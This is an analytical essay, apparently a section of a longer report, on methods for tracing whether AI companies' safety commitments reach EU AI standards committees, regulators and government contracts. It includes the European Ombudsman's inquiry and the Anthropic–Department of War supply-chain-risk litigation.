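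Counts of single words need the same care. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) combined word counts with close reading in a study of 454 OpenAI documents. Only 16 of 424 web articles contained some form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. The study also found that a 2023 article once tagged "Safety & Alignment" is now tagged only "Safety", a change visible because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier page. *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars* (Lee) proposes coding each sentence of AI companies' policies for who bears responsibility and how far the wording hedges it, much as the Larkfield table did for a handful of clauses.

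Critics can reply that close readers easily find what they expect. Someone who believes that companies write the rules can treat any similar idea as a paraphrase and any deletion as a favour to them. The *TIME* investigation is open to this criticism because both outside experts Perrigo quotes on the white paper worked for digital rights groups, and the article spends much more time on the requests that seemed to succeed than on the one about safety updates.

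Software doesn't remove this problem, because somebody has to choose the threshold, as Connecticut's missing match shows. But the same settings apply to every bill, and another researcher can change the ten sentences to five and run the search again. Close readers can achieve some of the same consistency by listing every request in the white paper and writing down what would count as success before they open the later drafts. A second reader who does not know who made each request can then mark it as granted, partly granted or refused.

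The list should also include requests from trade unions, rights groups and companies with less money. Suppose legislators granted three of OpenAI's four requests. That would suggest unusual influence if they granted only one in ten of everyone else's requests, but not if they granted three-quarters of those too.

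## Whether commitments can be followed through closed records and standards committees

The EU institutions published several drafts of the AI Act, so a researcher can check which of OpenAI's requests made it into the final text. But the committee writing the Act's technical standards keeps its drafts, minutes and membership list private. If its members copied a company's safety commitment into a draft, or read it and rejected it, an outsider might find no record of either.

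The standards apply to "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the joint pledges concern powerful general-purpose models, which fall under the EU's code of practice instead. The standards are still a good test of document tracing because researchers have attended the committee's meetings, a campaign group has tried to work out who its members are, and the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, spent fourteen months examining how open the process is.

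### From legal duty to harmonised standard

The AI Act requires companies to reduce the risks of a high-risk system to an "acceptable" level, but gives few details on how to judge that. Legislators left the details to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. In June 2021 they formed a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its standards will carry the legal presumption of compliance only once the European Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal.

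The guide by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023, last updated July 2025) divides the process into six steps. The last column of the table also draws on the rules that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC later described to the Ombudsman.

| Step | What happens | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks for standards on particular parts of the law and sets a delivery date | The request, in the Commission's public register |
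| Drafting | Experts in working groups write a text and pass it on once they reach consensus | A work programme, a website and a newsletter, but no working drafts, agendas or minutes |
| Enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments, and the working group accepts or rejects them | The complete draft, through a national standards body |
| Formal vote | National bodies accept or reject the revised text | Whether the standard goes on to publication or back for redrafting |
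| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | The final text, usually for a fee |
| Citation | The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act, then cites it | The decision and, since a court ruling in 2024, the text of the cited standard on request |

The enquiry is the best opportunity for a language genealogy because a researcher can save the complete draft and later compare it with the published standard. The comparison can show that "shall" became "should", but the reasons are more likely to be in the comments from national bodies, and CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents inside the organisations involved. Pouget and colleagues write that a working group sometimes settles a dispute by leaving out the contested material. The comparison would reveal such an omission only if it happened after the enquiry.

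The content of a standard may also be hard to check against what companies do. In food safety, experts can set a limit for lead and a laboratory can test for it. Pouget and colleagues think AI standards are unlikely to contain many limits of this kind, because AI systems vary so much and have such a short history. The standards will probably describe procedures that depend on expert judgement, and a company could follow every step and still sell a biased system.

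Even the public information can be misleading. JTC 21's online work programme is updated irregularly, and its dates may differ from those in the committee's confidential plans. In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC told the media that the work would take much of 2025 and, for some standards, part of 2026. A month later, press reports based on an internal timeline said that most of the standards would arrive shortly after August 2026 and would cover only part of the law's requirements. Anyone who relied on the official statement would have been too optimistic about the date and the coverage.

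By then the committee had missed its original delivery date of 30 April 2025. In February 2026 the European Commission wrote that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act and was "concerned by the delay". The standards were still in development that November, when the Ombudsman closed her inquiry. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so companies have more time than they expected. A researcher looking for a commitment in these standards should therefore record the matter as unfinished, since it is too early to call it stalled.

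### Fieldwork inside the committee

Gornet and Herman (2024) did fieldwork inside JTC 21 for *A peek into European standards making for AI*. They attended group meetings, collected information about the participants and held semi-structured interviews with 16 standardisation experts. They wanted to know who the experts were, why they had taken up this work and what made it difficult.

Experts from different kinds of organisation described quite different experiences of the standards system, but they agreed that it is complex and its procedures are hard to understand, that too few people are available to work on AI standards, and that the meetings are highly diplomatic, with economic and geopolitical interests at stake. Many were very critical of the system.

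Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), gives more detail about who drafts the standards. Large companies can afford to send several people, who work as a team. Academics and civil society experts are often frustrated because they struggle to find the time and money to take part. An organisation may therefore have a representative on the committee who cannot follow most of the drafts, and this partial absence is easy to overlook.

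The technical experts were also confused by what the Commission wanted from them. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with product safety, such as whether a toy would catch fire, but the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The experts were under pressure to deliver good standards on time as well. Gornet concludes that the main standard, the "AI Trustworthiness framework", risks largely repeating existing ethical and legal requirements.

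Gornet analysed 436 AI ethics charters and found that standards bodies tend to avoid difficult choices by keeping their texts general, so that standards repeat what the charters say. If a standard repeats a company's promise to "manage bias", a researcher tracing that promise would correctly record uptake, but an engineer reading the standard might still not know which test to run or what result would be bad enough to delay a product.

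Some of these findings did not depend on access to the committees. Anyone with the charters and the finished standards can check for repetition, and public dates show the delays. Attendance lists, if CEN-CENELEC released them, would show which organisations sent several people. It is harder to think of a document that would show that specialists were confused by the Commission's request. Minutes might record that a group postponed a clause on discrimination, but they are unlikely to record that nobody in the room felt qualified to write it.

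Fieldwork on a closed committee also leaves gaps. Gornet wrote most of the thesis by November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, so it doesn't cover later drafting. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge studied how the EU tries to control the private bodies that write its standards. They carried out ten research interviews and talked to many other policymakers and lobbyists in Brussels, but most would speak freely only off the record. They compared these conversations with policy documents, webinars and public conferences, but admit that they cannot give a specific source for some claims.

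Hennessy and Mügge's work is still a useful check on the official account. They report that the EU, by its own admission, has interfered in AI standards in exceptional ways, including by joining working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The European Commission describes its representatives as observers who explain the law and take no part in drafting. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an official can change a clause without drafting it, by saying that it will never pass the Commission's review. To find out how often that happened, a researcher would need to have attended the meetings or to read successive drafts alongside the minutes.

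### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, asked the secretariat of JTC 21 for a list of participants but got no answer. Many experts discuss their work openly on LinkedIn and tag one another in posts, so the group searched for people who claimed to be involved and identified 143 (*Bias baked in*, 2025).

Of the 143 people on the list, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, or 55% together. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The group found four current Microsoft employees, four from IBM and four from Huawei, while most European companies had only one representative. Gornet and Herman's 16 interviews would equal about a ninth of the people on this list, which is probably incomplete.

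The European Commission has given two accounts of the committee's balance. It acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but its later reply to the Ombudsman cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The committee may have changed, or the people who answered the questionnaire may not have been typical. How consultants were classified could also explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list counted as independents, the companies' share would fall from 55% to 38%. Outsiders cannot check how the questionnaire classified anyone, because its results are on a CEN-CENELEC online platform that requires a login.

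LinkedIn has its own bias, since consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their work on standards. A headcount also doesn't measure power. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work.

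One expert interviewed for the same investigation had seen people from seven countries raise their hands and voice very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until one realised that "they all have the same line manager". A membership list could not have revealed this. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, participants in JTC 21 meetings are identified only by name and country. Even if CEN-CENELEC released full minutes in that form, a reader could mistake one company's opinion for agreement among seven countries. The expert was anonymous and gave no date, so this account cannot show how common the practice is.

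In another interview, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies submit their internal policies, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". The closer the standard is to a company's policy, the easier it is for that company to comply.

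To confirm this for a particular commitment, a researcher would need the policy, the company's contribution and the first draft. The last two are on the closed platform. The policy and the finished standard might share wording, but both could have taken it from an international standard, since European committees try to reuse those. A company's expert may know the answer. The code of conduct would let that person discuss the company's own contribution more easily than anyone else's, because participants promise not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

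### The Ombudsman and the court ruling

Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission, on 12 May 2025, for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The department in charge replied 108 days later that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly, and that it neither held nor had access to documents that gave the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a review of that answer but did not. It had already complained to the Ombudsman in July.

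In its reply to her inquiry, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 and attended its meetings. Five people in the main unit, and a few elsewhere, could log in to the committee's folders. The folders include a list of members, which gives the national body that appointed each one but not their employer. Commission officials could therefore read committee papers that the Commission said it did not hold. A public body's reply that it holds no records doesn't show that its staff have never seen any.

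The Commission added that it would have to refuse such papers anyway, to protect the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sells standards. The EU's Court of Justice considered access to standards in a March 2024 ruling, after two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for the text of several harmonised standards. The Court decided that cited standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them. The Commission argued that an AI standard would become part of the law only when it was cited, so the ruling did not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas.

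Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not satisfied that this settled the matter. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published under the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not taken a position on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness. A later court case could still decide the question either way.

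The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports in its summary that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency and made a series of suggestions. The headline two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), mentioned only the request for transparency. A researcher who relied on the headline would miss that the complaint had failed on its main point.

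Anjinho's inquiry team inspected documents from the Commission, including some from the standards bodies. The public cannot read all of them, so it has to rely on her judgement that the Commission's review is meaningful. Her independence makes that judgement more credible than the Commission's own assurance, but she was investigating whether the Commission had behaved properly, not who had changed a clause.

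The complaint was more successful as research, because it prompted a detailed written reply from the Commission. The Commission disclosed that about a dozen officials had reviewed every draft standard in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It had also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirements, because that standard was based on a different understanding of risk. A company that has promised to follow ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore be keeping its promise without meeting those requirements.

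The complaint also produced a record of how the Commission's account of its own role changed. On 8 January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" and could review standards only once they had been drafted. Thirteen months later it wrote that it had a "central role" before, during and after the standards' development. It explained that the earlier quotation was incomplete and that the standards bodies remain responsible for technical content. That explanation is consistent with the earlier letter on content, but the change of emphasis is large, and the Ombudsman's questions probably contributed to it.

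### Evidence that reaches the public second-hand

METR was in a similar position to the Ombudsman when Anthropic gave it access to internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

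A plausible reason for the redaction is that details of how a laboratory doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors and could make the race more dangerous. But a redaction for this reason looks the same as one that hides an embarrassing result, and a reader cannot tell how strong the missing evidence was. Outsiders can infer that an organisation with access found the acceleration real, but they cannot repeat the estimate or judge whether another evaluator with the same data would have reached a factor of 1.5 instead.

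In its separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's wording, "less than a factor of two", was true on METR's figure of 1.97 but would also have been true of 1.1, so a reader with only that wording could not have known how close the figure was to the threshold of two. METR's willingness to criticise the report gives some reason to trust METR, since it suggests that access had not made it a mouthpiece for Anthropic. The problem remains that Anthropic decided what the public could read.

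The US government has released even less about its tests of new models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Participating companies and officials presumably know how the framework operates, but outsiders lack the details they would need to tell whether a company has kept a promise to let the government test its models.

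Outsiders can still see what happens to the models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events show that officials can delay or restrict a model even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Outsiders cannot tell from them what the officials tested or whether a particular result caused them to act.

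The refusal is weak evidence of how much testing takes place. Officials might keep the framework secret because the tests involve classified weapons information, or because there is hardly any testing to describe.

Newspaper reports of internal messages give outsiders another kind of partial access. In September 2026 the New York Times reported on internal emails at OpenAI. Readers of such reports usually see the passages that journalists selected, sometimes from messages that a source or a court process had already selected. An email can show that somebody knew about a problem on a given date, but it can also mislead without the reply. For example, a manager who wrote "ship it" on Monday may have received a worrying test result on Tuesday and cancelled the release by telephone.

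A researcher who bases a claim on emails like these should cite the newspaper and distinguish its quotations from its interpretation. The researcher should also ask who else received the message and what they did next. One employee's angry email is evidence of a disagreement, but a reply from the person with authority over the release would be much better evidence of what the company decided.

### Why a missing record can look like a stall

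Public bodies release more records than private committees because laws often require them to publish decisions or answer requests for documents. If researchers treat every missing record as evidence that a commitment stalled, they will conclude that commitments stall less often in public institutions even when they do not.

The following figures are invented. Suppose that 100 safety commitments reach a regulator and another 100 reach a private standards committee, and that each institution acts on 40 of them. Outsiders can find a record of 90% of the regulator's actions but only 25% of the committee's. The number they count depends on both quantities:

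recorded uptake = actual uptake × share of uptake with a record that outsiders can find

The result is 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%, for the regulator and 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%, for the committee. The regulator looks more than three times as responsive, although the two behaved identically.

Researchers can avoid treating closed files as evidence that a commitment was not taken up if they log them separately from files they read and found nothing in. The possible number of cases of uptake then ranges from the number found to that number plus the number of closed files.

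| Institution | Uptake found | File read, nothing found | File closed | Possible uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 36 | 58 | 6 | 36% to 42% |
| Standards committee | 10 | 10 | 80 | 10% to 90% |

The range for the committee is so wide that it is almost useless, but it includes the true figure of 40%, and "10% uptake, 90% stall" does not. The researcher can also use the range to decide where to work for the next month, because opening ten closed files at the committee would be much more informative than rereading the regulator's files.

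Scandals distort the picture in the other direction. Gornet recounts a 2008 dispute in which Microsoft's document format became an international standard although a rival format supported by IBM already was one. The proposal first failed, then reached the required 75% of votes. Critics alleged vote-buying and committee-stuffing, and an association opposed to the format compiled a public list of irregularities. Nobody compiles such a list for most votes on standards, because they do not have a company as powerful as IBM on the losing side. A researcher who learned about standards bodies mainly from this case could easily believe that misconduct is normal.

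Companies that allow outside review also create evidence that can be used against them. Anthropic's critics can quote METR on the August risk report because Anthropic gave METR access to the unredacted version. A competitor that refuses all outside review will have fewer documented faults, so comparisons between companies should account for how much each one let outsiders see.

### Ways into closed records and their costs

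An information request costs little, and other researchers can repeat it. TIME's article on OpenAI's white paper began with one. Requests work best for records that the public body must have. The Commission could say that it did not hold the minutes of JTC 21, but its standardisation request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report to it every six months, including on how they have involved smaller firms and societal groups. A researcher who reads the standardisation request closely will know that these reports ought to exist. The officials' comments from the February 2025 review are also worth requesting, although the Commission might withhold parts that quote the drafts.

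National authorities that take part in the committee may also hold their own comments, and their countries' laws may allow more access. The main drawback is delay. When a request has been refused after 108 days, an appeal can take even longer, and a company may have rewritten its policy before the documents arrive.

A researcher can also join the committee. The European Commission says experts can apply to take part in the standards work, usually through a national standards body, and many of these bodies charge a fee. A researcher who joins can read the drafts and see who speaks, but has to accept the code of conduct and may not be able to publish the most interesting evidence. Taking part can also change what is being studied. If the researcher suggests a better definition of "independent tester" and the group adopts it, the researcher has caused some of the uptake.

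For people outside the committee, the most regular account of its work is ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which a JTC 21 task group reviews before publication. CEN and CENELEC counted about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is meant to be factual but carries a warning that it does not represent the official position of the bodies it covers. It is useful for learning what stage a standard has reached, but it is a poor source on arguments between members.

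Insiders can explain what the newsletter leaves out, though faulty memory or self-interest may distort their accounts. Asking them for a document's title and date is often safer than asking for a copy, because they reveal less and the researcher can still make a precise information request. But even a title can identify the source if only six people received the document.

Negotiated access, like METR's, gives a researcher the best evidence but comes with the most conditions. The researcher and the company should agree in advance on who decides on redactions and whether the researcher may publicly disagree with them. It also helps if the published report describes each redaction in general terms, such as "three months of internal productivity data", and states whether the conclusion would hold without the redacted material. A company may reject these terms, so a researcher who insists on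 them may get no access.

Leaks can provide information that is unavailable by any other route. The internal timeline that reached the press in May 2025 corrected the official impression of when the AI standards would be ready, which mattered to companies preparing to comply. The case for using such a document is strong, because the information was important to the public and seems to have put few people at risk.

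Other leaks are harder to justify. Emails may name junior employees who had no say in a decision. A confidential safety report may describe an attack that still works. In a small committee, an unusual phrase can reveal whose copy leaked, and that person could lose their job. Researchers should publish only what they need to support their argument, remove names where they do not matter, and paraphrase where an exact quotation would expose someone. If they encourage anyone to break a confidentiality agreement, they should be honest about the danger, and academics will normally need ethics board approval first.

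The leaker's motive also matters. A delegate who is losing an argument over a draft may give it to a journalist to block it, and leave out a later version that met most of the objections. Before relying on a leaked draft, a researcher should look for a second source, compare the draft with the published texts and, where this would not endanger the source, ask the organisation to comment. Sometimes the leak can serve only as a lead. If it mentions a meeting with a regulator, for instance, the regulator may have to release its own record, which the researcher can cite instead.

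## Whether commitments reach government contracts

Government purchases usually produce more documents than standards committees do, because procurement laws require governments to advertise large contracts and explain how they will choose between bidders. The table traces a company's promise of outside red-teaming through the documents of an ordinary purchase.

| Document | How the promise could enter | How it could drop out |
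|---|---|---|
| Buying policy (the buyer's standing rules) | The rules tell staff to ask AI suppliers for independent test results | The rules cover only price, privacy and security |
| Request for proposals (the invitation to bid) | The buyer makes an outside test a condition, or awards points for one | Staff reuse a template for ordinary software |
| Bid | The company offers a test report or cites its safety framework | Nobody asked, so the company leaves it out |
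| Contract | The parties restate the promise or make the bid part of the agreement | The parties agree that the contract replaces all earlier statements |
| Acceptance record (the buyer's confirmation of delivery) | An official reads the test report and signs for it | An official ticks a box for "documentation received" |
| Renewal | The buyer asks for a new test because the model has changed | The contract renews on its old terms |

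A promise in a company's bid can be missing from the contract even if nobody decided to remove it. Many commercial contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed text replaces whatever the parties said before. A company could describe its red-teaming at length in its bid, win partly because of it, and have no contractual obligation to do it if the signed text doesn't mention it.

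### Federal and British buying rules

The main US federal rules for buying AI are in M-25-22, an April 2025 memorandum from the head of the White House's budget office. The memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI without undue delay or cost. It covers a purchase from market research to contract closeout, and includes instructions on monitoring performance and avoiding dependence on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

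A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. According to the National Law Review, agencies must publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. If an agency exempts a "high-impact" use from the minimum safeguards, it must publish the waiver and its reasons. Waivers are unusually good evidence because the agency itself records its decision not to apply a safeguard.

Most of these duties fall on the agency, which must get the necessary information from the vendor. In a later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, the budget office said that agencies buying large language models should obtain an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model, and a model, system or data card. A system card can therefore routinely become part of a federal purchase file.

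Neither M-25-22 nor M-26-04 requires vendors to supply a safety framework. An agency may ask for one anyway, and its staff can read the frameworks that California makes large developers publish. But a company that breaks its framework breaches its contract only if the contract refers to the framework.

British law makes it easier to find out whether a buyer checked a promise. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, most public bodies outside Scotland must set at least three performance indicators for a contract worth more than £5 million. They must also publish the contract and, at least once a year, an assessment of the supplier's performance. If one indicator were independent testing of every major model update, anyone could look up the result. But the buyer chooses the indicators and may prefer to measure uptime, cost and response times. It can also withhold information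 that is commercially sensitive or would harm national security if published.

### Anthropic's restrictions on military use

In the best-documented case, the buyer wanted a safety commitment removed. Anthropic's usage policy, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out what customers may not do with its Claude models. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, refused to accept two of the policy's restrictions.

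Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits and set out the history in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

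The original wording of those two restrictions is not certain. In the March order, Lin quoted a statement from Anthropic that the policy had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. In August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she quoted only the part from "prohibited" onward. The longer quotation suggests that the 2025 policy covered these uses in more general language, and that the parties only began to treat them as two named exceptions in later negotiations. If so, a researcher who searched the 2025 policy for "lethal autonomous warfare" might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the restriction was new.

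The restrictions depended entirely on the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce them through its software and could not directly see how the Department used the model. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If anyone checked whether the Department was respecting the restrictions, the government probably has the record, and it may well be classified.

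The Department did vet Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025, the Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, certified Claude for sensitive unclassified work. The Department and cloud providers also tested each new model before approving it for operations. Records of these approvals would be useful to a researcher, but they mainly concern security and performance. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, with the restrictions still in place.

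That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. The main documents of the dispute date from 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Memorandum from Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department | Every Department contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use" |
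| 26 February | Public statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree |
| 27 February | Social media posts by President Trump and Hegseth | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products, and military contractors must stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth's formal determination | Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" |
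| 4 March | Two letters to Anthropic, each citing a different law | Notice of the designation |
| 5 March | Memorandum from the Department's chief information officer | Staff must remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 26 March | Lin's preliminary injunction | The government may not enforce the February posts or one of the designations for now |
| 27 August | Lin's summary judgment | Those measures were unlawful |
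| 25 September | Ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington | The designation under the other law stands |

Negotiations continued after 27 February, although someone with only the formal papers would think they ended that day. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the Department's chief negotiator, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had written the memorandum in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat.

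At the March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". By then, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company in alarm, and a partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. They were reacting to both the posts and the designation, so nobody can say how much damage the ban alone did.

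### The case for each side

The Department's central argument was that elected leaders and their officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Michael also gave practical reasons, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This concern is serious because a commander cannot always wait for a supplier to respond.

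Anthropic argued that the restrictions reflected what its models could safely do. Amodei told the Department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. Before the designation, Amodei had also confirmed that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

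Both sides accepted that the Department could stop buying Claude, but they disagreed about whether it could also label the company a security risk.

The technical dispute depended on whether people meant the installed model or a later version. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not change or switch off a model once the Department had installed it, and the government largely retreated from Michael's claim. But Anthropic trains every new version, and the Department will want new versions, so a later model could end up refusing uses that the contract restricts. The Department could test for such refusals, and Lin noted that it had never explained why its own tests would be inadequate.

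### How two courts explained the same decision

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied partly on the memorandum in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also considered the timing. The restrictions had been in place long before anyone called the company a risk, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public statement.

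The appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about motive by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from a little-known news site, quotes the opinion at length, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the same outcome. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not because of its support for AI regulation. The same three judges had called the refusal "the impetus" in an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026) reproduces.

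Both rulings can stand because they apply different statutes. The law in Lin's case concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system. The majority in Washington read the other law, from 2018, as covering "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion and that openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify.

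The courts' disagreement over motive is harder to reconcile, and it matters for anyone who hopes to infer motives from documents. The judges disagreed even with emails, contract drafts, internal memoranda and sworn statements, far more than most researchers see. Perhaps each court was partly right. The refusal explains why the Department wanted to replace Anthropic, while the public criticism better explains why it announced such sweeping penalties before completing the required paperwork.

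Summaries of the case can also mislead. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk, the reverse of her position as quoted in Bot Mutiny. The Clearinghouse is more useful for dates, recording that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it reversed pro-executive rulings in three earlier cases.

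This commitment does not fit neatly under either uptake or stall. It had reached a government supply chain, because the Department's platform partners had agreed to the usage policy. The designation was a recorded decision that acted on the commitment, but it penalised the company for keeping it. A researcher should code such cases separately, as "rejected", or a count of uptake will include some of the strongest opposition.

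The case is also unusual because it went to court. Anthropic saw the papers behind the designation only after it sued, and the contract emails became part of the official record because the government had to justify its decision. Most negotiations over safety terms end with a signed contract or one side withdrawing, and the drafts stay private. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Some may have had no restrictions to defend, while others may have dropped theirs quietly. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, future suppliers will be less likely to contest terms in ways that leave a public record.

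Outsiders can learn little about OpenAI's agreement with the Department without seeing the contract. Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal message that The Information published. He was writing about a rival within hours of losing his own deal, so his opinion is weak evidence. The contract would show what OpenAI had promised, and test records might show whether the safety layer worked.

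### How cities buy AI

City governments buy products that are much more ordinary. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), by Johnson and colleagues, draws on interviews with employees who handle purchasing in seven US cities. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves, so they relied on vendors. Employees repeatedly said that AI had to go through all the existing purchasing procedures, which combine laws, regulations and local custom.

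Johnson and colleagues found that these older procedures determine who in the city has power over a purchase and which values the city uses to judge a product. Whether a safety commitment reaches a contract may therefore depend on whether an existing form asks about it. If a city's software questionnaire asks only about encryption and disability access, a bidder probably won't volunteer its red-team results. Some of the cities had begun to adapt their procedures for AI.

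Tender records also miss many purchases. A department may be able to buy a cheap subscription without inviting bids, accept a free trial, or order through a reseller that already has a contract. An existing supplier can add AI to its product in a software update, which may involve no new purchase. Even the Defense Department first got Claude through Palantir, so a search for tenders won by Anthropic would have missed it.

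These gaps can make safety commitments look more common than they are. Suppose a city uses 40 AI tools. It bought 10 through tenders, 8 of them with a safety clause, and got the remaining 30 by other routes, only 3 of them with a clause. Someone who checked only the tender records would conclude that 80% of the tools have a clause, when the true share is 27.5% (11 of 40). An error in this direction is plausible because a formal tender gives lawyers and security staff more chances to ask for a clause. A better study would start with a list of the tools the city uses and trace each one back to its purchase.

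In its guide, Data & Society advises researchers to look for contracts on city websites and in council meeting archives, and to file public records requests. The federal freedom of information law does not apply to cities, which have their own rules and often charge for copies. The guide's most useful question about a contract is whether anyone consults it after signing, and what happens when they do.

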